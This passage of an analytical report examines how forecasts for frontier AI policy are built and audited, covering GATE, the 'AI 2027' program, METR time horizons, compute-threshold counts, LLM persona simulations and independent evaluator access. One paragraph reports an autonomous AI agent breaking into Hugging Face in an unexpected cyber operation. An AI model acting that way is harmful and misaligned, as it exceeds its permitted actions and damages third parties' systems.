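|---|---|---|
| What drives progress | Investment, through computing power and algorithms | The date |
| Feedback | Automation raises output, which pays for more AI | None |
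| Output | Growth, investment, share of tasks automated | A test score or task length |
| Can represent a limit on computing power | Yes | No |
| Data for an early test | Spending and computing power each year | Scores of newly released models |

The fourth row matters most for a policy question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do one-hour tasks, and that both task length and the computing power used in training have grown fourfold a year. A government is considering a rule that would slow the growth in computing power to twofold a year. In a model where task length rises in proportion to computing power, AI reaches 16-hour tasks after two years without the rule and 4-hour tasks with it. A trend line based only on the date gives 16 hours either way, so the rule's estimated effect is zero. Both models fit the past data perfectly because computing power grew at a steady rate, so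 more data of this kind could not show which model is right about the rule.

The trend line is better for forecasting what happens next year without a new rule. It needs two numbers, and anyone can test the forecast within months. GATE needs many more inputs, some of which are hard to measure. For example, Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that GATE allocates 90% of computing power to training in 2024 and 70% in 2028. Their own forecast uses 40% for 2025 and 30% for 2028.

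In 2028 the two shares differ by a factor of 2.3. Kumar and Manning expect total computing power for AI to grow 4.1-fold a year, so if everything else were equal, choosing one share over the other would move a date by only about seven months. The two shares may also measure different things, since Kumar and Manning leave out computing power for experiments and count only models that developers release. An auditor should settle the definitions before asking which figure is right.

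A trend line also doesn't show what its score means for the economy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them easy to use in training. Progress may not have accelerated on tasks without checkable answers. GATE at least has an explicit rule for converting AI capability into automated tasks, so critics can challenge it. Someone who infers economic change directly from a test score uses a similar rule without writing it down.

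A report that describes a model's structure properly, as TRACE and ODD require, would explain all of this in a paragraph. An official who reads that a model's only driver is the date can see that it has no policy scenario. GATE's users can change its parameters in an online tool, which helps with sensitivity analysis but can't reveal a structural assumption that no setting controls.

### The program behind "AI 2027"

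In April 2025 a group now called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a story in which AI systems automate AI research and far surpass humans within about three years. A simulation estimated when AI would match the best human programmers. Its builders published a description of the simulation and its code, and two months later titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, compared them.

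*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines a program of only about 300 lines, short enough for one person to go through in their spare time. It identifies places where the description and the code did not match, but much of the critique concerns superexponential growth. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, whereas in some runs of the original program, each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete took 10% less time than the one before.

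If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on, for a total of 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. Under this formula, AI's task length doubles infinitely many times within 50 months, and the formula gives no value from then on. The 50-month limit doesn't depend on how capable AI was at the start.

An auditor can expose the problem by testing an extreme value and asking how long AI takes to reach tasks of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

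| Task length at the start | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

Starting from one second instead of one hour, a 3,600-fold reduction, delays the predicted date by almost five years with the exponential curve but by only 16 months with the superexponential curve. A forecast that uses the superexponential curve therefore barely responds to evidence about what AI can do now, even though that evidence is supposed to drive the forecast.

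*The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had already looked through the code, suspected the curve, and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, but had missed the full extent of the curve's oddity and several other faults. A sensitivity analysis like this does not replace checking each line of the description against the code that implements it.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, checked titotal's article for errors before it was published. An update to the model on 8 June 2025 addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most still stood. The modellers replied that publishing the least bad model available was worthwhile because others could then see its reasoning, criticise it and build on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but argues that titotal sometimes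 asked too much in demanding that every curve match past data.

Both sides have a point about past data. A curve that fits the past closely can still be wrong about the future, as the two models of computing power showed. But people who assume superexponential growth are making a strong claim, that each doubling will be easier than the last, and they should offer some evidence for it. If a model is the least bad one available, that is a good reason to publish it but a weaker reason for a government to rely on it.

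By the end of 2025 the group had replaced the program with the AI Futures Model. One of its main outputs is the date of the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The builders set this point by choosing a task length on METR's chart that AI must reach. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had cut the required task length from three years to one, impressed by a new AI model. With a doubling time of four months, that cut brings the date forward by about six months without any change in the trend.

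The group has acknowledged this weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses", including that perhaps no finite length corresponds to the Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the point, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on the companies' revenue.

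A good written report would have been enough to show that the original model allowed superexponential growth, because its builders disclosed the assumption. But it took the public code to find how that assumption affects the dates and where the report and the code didn't match.

### A forecast checked after 20 months

METR's chart shows the "time horizon" of AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. Models usually succeed on tasks that take people a short time and fail on those that take a long time. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate, and the time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about one hour, and over the long run the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

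If the horizon was one hour in March 2025 and doubled every seven months, the long-run trend gives 2^(20/7), or about 7.2 hours, for November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The long-run trend therefore underestimated the longest reported horizon by a factor of almost four.

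| Doubling time from March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's long-run trend) | 7 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours (the longest METR reported) |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR's newest estimate) | 47 hours |
| 3 months | 102 hours |

A constant doubling time of 3.6 months from one hour would have given 47 hours, not 27. The difference may be because progress sped up during the period or because METR had changed the task set.

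Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so they can't measure a 27-hour horizon. In January 2026, METR released a revised version with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. The November version added far longer tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from these. Because the back-test compares measurements made with different sets of tasks, faster-than-expected AI progress can't be assumed to explain the whole fourfold gap.

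The best remedy is to run some older AI models on the new tasks and see whether their horizons change. METR did part of this in January, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared the old trend with a mixed one that keeps the old estimates for the three earliest models. The long-run doubling time was 196 days in both, which is reassuring, but the newer part of the trend became steeper. Kokotajlo and colleagues list this faster trend among their reasons for shortening their forecast, so a change in METR's tasks directly affected a prediction of when AI will replace programmers.

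Individual estimates are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's newest rate.

Some forecasters did much better than the seven-month line. METR's first report mentioned a faster recent trend, with a doubling time of three to five months, based on only six data points. The table shows that the outcome fell within this range. Around the end of 2025, an informal poll of METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32. So far it has passed 16 hours but not 32. The poll question applied only if METR was still reporting a similar measure, and few forecasts state such a condition in advance.

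*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

#### Does the horizon describe real work?

An accurate trend in test scores can still give a wrong picture of the work that a policy concerns. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

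A rough version of METR's method, applied to these figures, gives a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October. This takes three and six hours as the typical task lengths and fits a curve through the two points for each month. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and the doubling time is about five months instead of 3.6. Two points are too few to test the shape of a curve, and OpenAI's tasks and AI models differ from METR's, so these numbers only roughly indicate the size of the gap.

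In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue for a stronger conclusion, that AI forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work and that the gap is growing. METR's newer tests support this on one issue. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

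Still, success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is not slow. At least for a 50% success rate, the data support Naam's claim about the level more clearly than the claim about the rate of growth. Naam used an 80% success rate, where the two may differ more.

#### When the surprise goes the other way

Several checks of "AI 2027" against events have reached different results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose to group by category, which was less flattering to the scenario, and published both sets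 of figures.

In November 2026, by contrast, the estimated speed-up from AI was higher than forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, another leading developer, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that outcome a probability under 4%.

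The 1.7 is probably 2 to the power of 0.8, which is 1.74. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and raising those figures to the same power gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, the AI Futures Model might have done reasonably well. The size of its failure therefore depends on an estimate that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

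Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7. These runs had a median of February 2027 for the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human ones without AI. Filtering is a legitimate way to use new evidence, but if fewer than 4% of the runs from even the most aggressive version pass the filter, the new forecast depends on combinations of parameters that the builders had considered very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model was wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and an official would be wise to give those at least as much weight as the filtered forecast.

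From a standard report, readers would have learned that few tasks in the data were longer than eight hours, so any time horizon forecast beyond that length went outside the range of the evidence. They would not have learned which of the two trends to extend.

### How many AI models will pass a compute threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of AI models above each compute threshold up to 2028. They project total computing power for AI, then assign a share of it to training. They divide that share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different random inputs and report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

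| Models released by the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP (US export rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The ranges leave out a disagreement that the paper describes, although they look wide enough. Computing power used in training grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while another analyst projected 3.4-fold growth in computing power for AI. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times as much weight as the first, for an average of (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 = 4.1. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

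With that noise, 90% of the draws fall between about 3.3 and 4.9. The historical rate of 6.3 is more than four standard deviations from the average, so it practically never occurs in the simulation, even though it had a quarter of the weight in that average. After four years, growth of 6.3-fold a year would produce more than five times as much computing power as growth of 4.1-fold. The range shows uncertainty around the weighted average of the two sources but doesn't show how far apart they are. The FDA's pooled median also hid the gap between its specialists, but its prediction range at least included runs from all of them.

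#### The check against past years

Kumar and Manning also ran the model for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold. The evidence is weaker than that, for three reasons.

- The model's pattern came from 2017 to 2023, so the test years were among the years used to build it.
- In four of the 12 comparisons for fixed thresholds, the observed count was zero and so was the whole range.
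- The forecast uses a different version of one important input from the version in the check.

That input is the share of all training computation that goes to the largest model. If the largest model takes 50%, at most two models can be that big, but if it takes 5%, 20 can. In the check, the share was equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so its median was 27.5%. For the forecast, Kumar and Manning used a distribution with a median of about 16%, because they expected more companies to train very large models. Their view is reasonable, but the change means that nobody has tested the version that produced the forecast. An appendix gives the results with the original distribution.

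The table of how computing power was divided in 2023 also contains a small error. It gives three of the shares as 0.00011%, 0.0010% and 0.010%, but dividing the printed amounts by the printed total gives 0.011%, 0.11% and 1.0%. Someone seems to have added percentage signs to fractions. This doesn't affect the forecast, because the amounts are consistent.

#### Counting the models

Epoch AI's public list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries and covers releases up to about the middle of 2025. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule them out. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 models above the threshold by the end of 2025, so the count reached the bottom of their range about six months early. A fair test of their 2026 range needs a count through the end of that year.

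The count is itself partly modeled, because many developers don't disclose how much computation they use and Epoch AI estimates some figures from test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵ could easily be below the threshold. Eight of the 33 entries have no figure, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. An auditor comparing the forecast with the count should therefore treat the count as a range too, perhaps from 25 to 55.

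Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. The closeness of these estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because both teams used Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Epoch AI's range is much wider because it changed three inputs together: investment, the number of models released each year, and the number close to the largest. Epoch AI also added up the electricity that all the projected training would need in 2030, found the total unreasonably high, and lowered its investment assumption. This is a useful test of an extreme value, and Kumar and Manning's approach would benefit from it too.

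Under both projections, a fixed threshold will cover far more models every year. Kumar and Manning compare this with a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. With the moving threshold, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The contrast between a rising count and a steady one would probably hold even if the exact numbers are wrong.

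Almost every weakness in this forecast is visible in the paper. Kumar and Manning state the weights, call them subjective, describe the change in the input and report the alternatives. Their report would deservedly do well on a checklist. But readers would have to work out for themselves how far 6.3 is from 4.1 to learn what the 90% range leaves out.

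## Adapting reporting and review to frontier AI policy

Builders of AI policy models can meet many of the same requirements as builders of tobacco models. Other requirements depend on data that tobacco researchers have and AI researchers lack, such as decades of surveys and a public record of deaths.

### What carries over and what breaks

The requirements to state the question, trace the model's lineage, publish the code, date every input and register tests in advance apply unchanged to frontier AI policy. The €31 billion figure and the "AI 2027" program already illustrate why written definitions and public code matter. Registered tests are more useful for AI than for tobacco because the results come sooner. The FDA's nicotine projections cannot be sharply tested until 2050, while Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2026 can be tested that December.

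Short data series are harder to deal with. Kumar and Manning often had only six data points for calibrating an input. If the logarithms of yearly figures scatter around a straight line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the line's slope after *n* years is

σ / √(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12)

Suppose computing power in the data grows fourfold a year, and a typical year's figure is above or below the trend by a factor of two. With six years of data, the 95% range for the growth rate runs from about 2.5-fold to 6.3-fold a year, which includes both rates that Kumar and Manning averaged. With 50 years of data, roughly what the smoking interviews behind the CISNET rates provide, the range would be within 2% of fourfold. Builders should therefore print the number of data points beside every fitted parameter.

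Parameters also go out of date within months. For years, developers trained each generation of AI models with far more computing power than the last. In late 2024, headlines declared this approach finished because companies reportedly no longer saw enough return from it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described these headlines but argued that the race to train bigger models was not over. The growth rate a forecaster assumed for computing power could therefore depend on the month they chose it.

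Companies hold much of the important data. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates of training computation above 10²⁵ FLOP as high-precision. In a test, its method of inferring computation from benchmark scores put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

The most serious harms may never have happened, so there may be no record to check a model against. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, calls it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. A modeller working in June would have counted zero such cases, which is weak evidence about how likely one was. An event with a one-in-five chance each year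 still has an 11% chance of not occurring in ten years.

The FDA's way of reporting results also fails for rare events. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs end in a loss of €1 trillion and the others in no loss. The median and the 5th and 95th percentiles are all zero, although the average loss is €20 billion. Builders should report the average and the share of runs that exceed a stated loss. If they cannot defend a probability for the loss, they can calculate the probability at which the decision would change. A rule that costs €1 billion a year and halves the chance of a €1 trillion loss is worth its cost if the yearly chance would otherwise be above 0.2%. Officials can then debate whether the chance is that high without treating the model's output as a measurement of it.

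A rule can change the behaviour that the model forecasts. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that rules may deter developers from releasing models, and Epoch AI says that its projection ignores any effect of regulation on the count. Comparing the forecast with the real count might not reveal this effect. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 24 above 10²⁶. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore cuts the count by a factor of 3.2. At the same rate, doubling it cuts the count by a factor of about 1.4, to 54, which leaves about 23 models between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developers of half of those models trimmed their training to stay under the threshold, the count would drop from 77 to about 66, well inside the forecast's range of 51 to 119.

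Simulation builders can publish one run that assumes nobody reacts to the rule and another that assumes a stated reaction. They should also expect some useful forecasts to turn out wrong because officials act on them. For example, if a forecast shows that a threshold would cover too many AI models and officials raise it, the rule will cover fewer models than forecast.

### A one-page form

The form has entries for these problems and for the requirements that carry over. The last column is filled in for the compute threshold forecast.

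| Entry | What to write | Compute threshold forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Question and decision | One question, and who will use the answer | How many AI models will exceed a compute threshold each year to 2028? For officials who set thresholds |
| Main claim | Quantity, date, range, conditions | 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026 (90% range 51 to 119), if the threshold and the definition of a model don't change |
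| Status | Measured, modelled or judged | Modelled, with important inputs set by judgement |
| Builders and funder | Names, employers, interests | Kumar (University of Edinburgh), Manning (Centre for the Governance of AI); builders to add funder |
| Version and data | Date of the version, last year of data | 25 April 2025; data for 2017–2023 |
| Lineage | Earlier models and datasets | Epoch AI's database of notable models; another analyst's projection of computing power |
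| Code | Link, and whether an outsider has run it | Promised in the paper; builders to add link |
| Weakest important inputs | Value, source, number of data points | Growth of 4.1-fold a year (average of two sources, weighted 3 to 1 by judgement); largest model's share of computation (median about 16%, by judgement) |
| Data that only companies hold | What is missing and what replaces it | Training computation of most models; estimates, some from benchmark scores |
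| Outside the range | Plausible values that the runs almost never include | Growth at the historical 6.3-fold a year |
| Rare outcomes | Average, and share of runs beyond a stated loss | None. The forecast counts models and does not measure danger |
| Reactions | How the rule or forecast could change behaviour | Not modelled; developers may train below the threshold or hold back releases |
| Registered test | Date, data, who checks, what counts as failure | January 2027: an outsider counts the models. The forecast fails if the whole plausible range of the count is outside 51 to 119 |
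| Review | Who checked what | Workshop poster at ICML, a machine learning conference; builders to add any check of the code |
| Expiry date | When officials should stop using the numbers | 31 December 2026 |
| Withdraw early if | Events that end the forecast's use | The threshold or the definition of a model changes; computing power grows less than 3.3-fold or more than 4.9-fold in a year; someone finds an error that moves the median by a tenth |

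The expiry date comes from the disagreement about how fast computing power grows. If it grows 6.3-fold a year and the model assumes 4.1-fold, the projection falls behind by a factor of 1.54 each year and is wrong by a factor of two after ln 2 ÷ ln 1.54 = 1.6 years, or 19 months. Doubling the computation raises the count by a factor of about 1.4, which would move the median for the end of 2026 from 77 to about 109, close to the top of the published range. Nineteen months after publication is late November 2026, which the form rounds to the end of the year. A stricter auditor would count the 19 months from the end of 2023, when the data stop, and the numbers would have expired in July 2025, three months after publication.

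Half of the forecast, the 10²⁶ figures, lost its purpose much sooner. Those figures were relevant to the US export rule, which the Commerce Department abandoned the month after the paper appeared. The 10²⁵ figures could also lose their purpose, because Article 51 of the AI Act (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

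The definition of a model matters as much as the threshold. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. If regulators counted such versions separately, the total would jump without any new large training run.

Withdrawal would mean that officials stop citing the numbers in new documents. The paper should stay online, because later auditors need it to see how the forecast performed.

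The registered test is weaker than it looks because the public count may be about as uncertain as the forecast. If a count of 77 had the same proportional error as Epoch AI's 2025 count, the true number could be anywhere from 58 to 128.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

In some policy simulations, the modeller writes a short description of each person, called a persona, and a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) chooses that person's actions. In a version of the town built this way, the program would tell 200 personas about the rule and count how many chose to quit. An auditor would find no quit rate in the assumptions log, because the 10% would come from the language model's choices rather than from a parameter.

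Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, a paper for a workshop in April, propose conditions for using such simulations. They worry about misuse as well as error. A simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government design better services, or help it find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. They set three preconditions:

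- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. The simulation should play no significant role in a decision unless its builders have checked it against what the community reports, calibrated it with the community's participation and disclosed the differences within the group that it can't capture.
- Builders should not simulate people without their participation. Members of the group should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should have a formal chance to contest the results.
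- Nobody should simulate without accountability. The official record should name who made each important choice, and whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation.

They also want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports" and keep them up to date. These would cover who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret it and how it has performed in use. Reporting performance in use is a helpful addition to ordinary reporting standards, which mostly describe a model at one moment.

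Luo and colleagues argue that ordinary tests of accuracy don't work here because nobody can observe the results of a policy that a government rejected. The FDA's model has the same problem. More distinctively, they argue that once a provisional result enters the policy record, it can become an established baseline that later modellers calibrate against.

The demand for participation has a weakness, because Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between the simulation and the community's reports as a failure of the model, and people are often wrong about what they will do. Max and colleagues objected for this reason when Philip Morris International based its uptake rates on what people said before IQOS was on sale. A community's account of its past and present is stronger evidence than its predictions. The demand for independent validation is easier to defend, and the FDA's nicotine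 model might not meet it either, since the agency hired the company that organised the review.

#### Testing whether the wording drives the result

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested how much small choices in a simulation's set-up matter. In their first experiment, language models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

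Every persona described the same strategic player who wants the highest payoff. The team wrote the description as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

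Against an opponent who always cooperates, GPT-5.2 averaged 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. That is the largest possible difference, since cooperating earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5. The model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph.

An auditor would still want to check how unreadable replies affected the results. If the program could not read a reply after one retry, it counted the reply as a defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable replies would make players seem less cooperative. The team recorded which replies were unreadable, so this is easy to check.

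The second experiment put 100 personas on a simulated social network for 15 rounds to discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Their opinions never changed. The team measured what share of interactions were between personas on the same side. Doubling the posts each persona saw, from five to ten, raised that share from 54% to 57%. Changing how long the personas remembered posts made no significant difference. Starting with fewer connections between like-minded personas lowered the share to 46%.

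In a separate test of who held the best-connected positions, the share was at least 69% in every version, although those networks had the same pattern of connections per persona as the 54% network and a similar starting level of like-minded links. This gap of at least 15 points is larger than most of the effects the team set out to measure, so it is worth asking whether it comes from how the team drew the networks or calculated the share.

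Ye and colleagues turn these lessons into an "audit card" with five steps. For the town, an auditor could fill it in like this:

1. State the claim. "The rule raises the share of smokers who quit within a year by at least three percentage points."
2. List the changes to try, and sort them. The layout of the persona, the order of the instructions and the choice of language model should not matter to the claim. The price of cigarettes and the number of friends who smoke might matter in reality too.
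3. Before running anything, record the alternatives, the language models, the number of runs and the result that would count as the claim surviving.
4. Report how far each change moved the result, with its uncertainty.
5. Give a verdict. The claim is "robust", "scope-limited" if it holds only under certain real conditions, "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on details such as layout, or "inconclusive".

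The sorting in step 2 is the most useful part because it separates results that change with the price of cigarettes, which may help officials understand smokers, from results that change with the layout of a table, which do not. The team describes its own experiments as illustrations, not full audits under the card.

The number of runs required limits how thoroughly anyone can test a simulation. The accompanying checklist has 13 kinds of design choice. Trying two alternatives for each, one at a time, takes 27 set-ups including the original. With four language models and 30 runs per set-up for each model, that is 3,240 runs. Testing every combination of choices would take more than 190 million. Ye and colleagues reply that exploratory work needs less checking than policy claims, and that builders should test the choices most relevant to the claim and list the ones they skipped. Testing choices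 one at a time can still miss interactions between them.

A simulation that passes this audit still needs to be compared with real people, because it can be stable and wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 barely reacted to the change of layout, but a program that always gave the same wrong answer would not react at all.

#### What the Aqua Book adds

HM Treasury defines a black-box model as one whose internal workings nobody can see, easily understand or briefly explain, and usually puts AI in that category. It advises the commissioner and analyst to discuss whether such a model suits the problem before anyone builds it. During design, the analyst should set aside data for a final test, plan automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and decide when the model will need retraining. Subject experts should check the outputs. After delivery, the analyst may regularly report on the model's "health" to the commissioner,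 because a model trained on old data can perform worse as the world changes.

This covers changes over time, which the audit card largely leaves out. But it is written for AI in general and has no test for the wording of personas. A department that commissions a simulated population should ask for both and record the exact version of the language model. If the provider retires that version, nobody can rerun the simulation, so the expiry date should be no later than the retirement date.

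### Who could review

Reviewers of an AI policy model may need figures that companies keep secret. Two developers have recently given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

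These assessors examine companies and their AI systems, which is a different job from checking a forecast. But their access would suit them to a narrow task, counting how many of a company's training runs exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. They could publish only the total, much as the owner of confidential data can run an auditor's checks and return only the totals.

Redaction is the main obstacle to adapting these practices to frontier AI policy. Anthropic said that it removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report because publishing it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have METR's conclusion but can't reproduce the reasoning. A reviewer of a policy model could reduce this problem by reporting the result with and without the secret evidence, so that readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

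METR would also have a conflict of interest in some reviews. Several forecasts extrapolate from its time horizons, so it should not be the only judge of whether they are sound. Levy and Meza had the same problem in judging smoking rates they had helped to estimate. Epoch AI would have the same conflict in reviews of forecasts that use its database.

The European Commission can demand information instead of negotiating for it. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office can request technical documents from general-purpose model providers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Officials can also interview employees, and the office has hired 38 more staff, as Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports.

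The office first used these powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests, one about safety and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers, which should make the figures more reliable than estimates from benchmark scores.

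The Commission could use such answers to publish an annual count of models above the threshold. The count would reveal no company's secrets and would give every forecaster a reliable figure to check forecasts against. However, the law provides for these requests so that the Commission can check compliance, and its lawyers would have to decide whether it could also use the answers to publish a count. The Commission also has an interest in showing that its Act works, so it should supply the data and let others judge the forecasts.

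For a high-stakes model, a body such as the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee could choose the reviewers, so that the department that commissioned the model does not control its validation. A small panel might include a forecaster from another field, a programmer to run the code, and someone who has access to company data but did not produce any of the model's inputs.

### Objections to a standard

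A standard form can make a guess look official, since a completed form resembles an approval. Luo and colleagues describe how provisional results gain authority, but this happens without forms too. The €31 billion was still in a headline five years later, with no expiry date attached. The best safeguard is the status entry near the top of the form, where the builders have to write "judged" if that is what the number is. Officials should also copy that word whenever they quote the number, because otherwise the form could still make a guess look official.

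Another objection is that AI moves faster than any review, and a government facing an urgent threat can't wait for one. Most of the form takes little time to fill in, because a careful paper such as Kumar and Manning's already contains nearly all the information required. The slow parts are running the code and finding reviewers. HM Treasury accepts that the need for urgent analysis can outweigh the risk of poor quality, and says the analyst should then state which checks were missing. A department could act on an unreviewed model, give it an expiry date a few months away and finish the review before renewing it. This works only if someone has the power to let the model lapse, since the UK's overdue reviews of its regulations suggest that a date alone is not enough.

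The hardest objection to answer is that standards favour modellers with money, because large organisations can pay for thousands of runs and for someone to write the documentation. But the form itself costs little, and one person can audit a short public program, as titotal did. A small team can also meet the standard without running every test by listing the choices it hasn't tested, as Ye and colleagues suggest.

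Access to data is a bigger advantage than money. An AI company could report exact figures for training computation, while an independent team would have to write "unknown", and the company's form would look better even if nobody could check it. Regulators should therefore treat any figure that no outsider has checked as missing. They could also give every team the same basic data, as CISNET does with its smoking histories.
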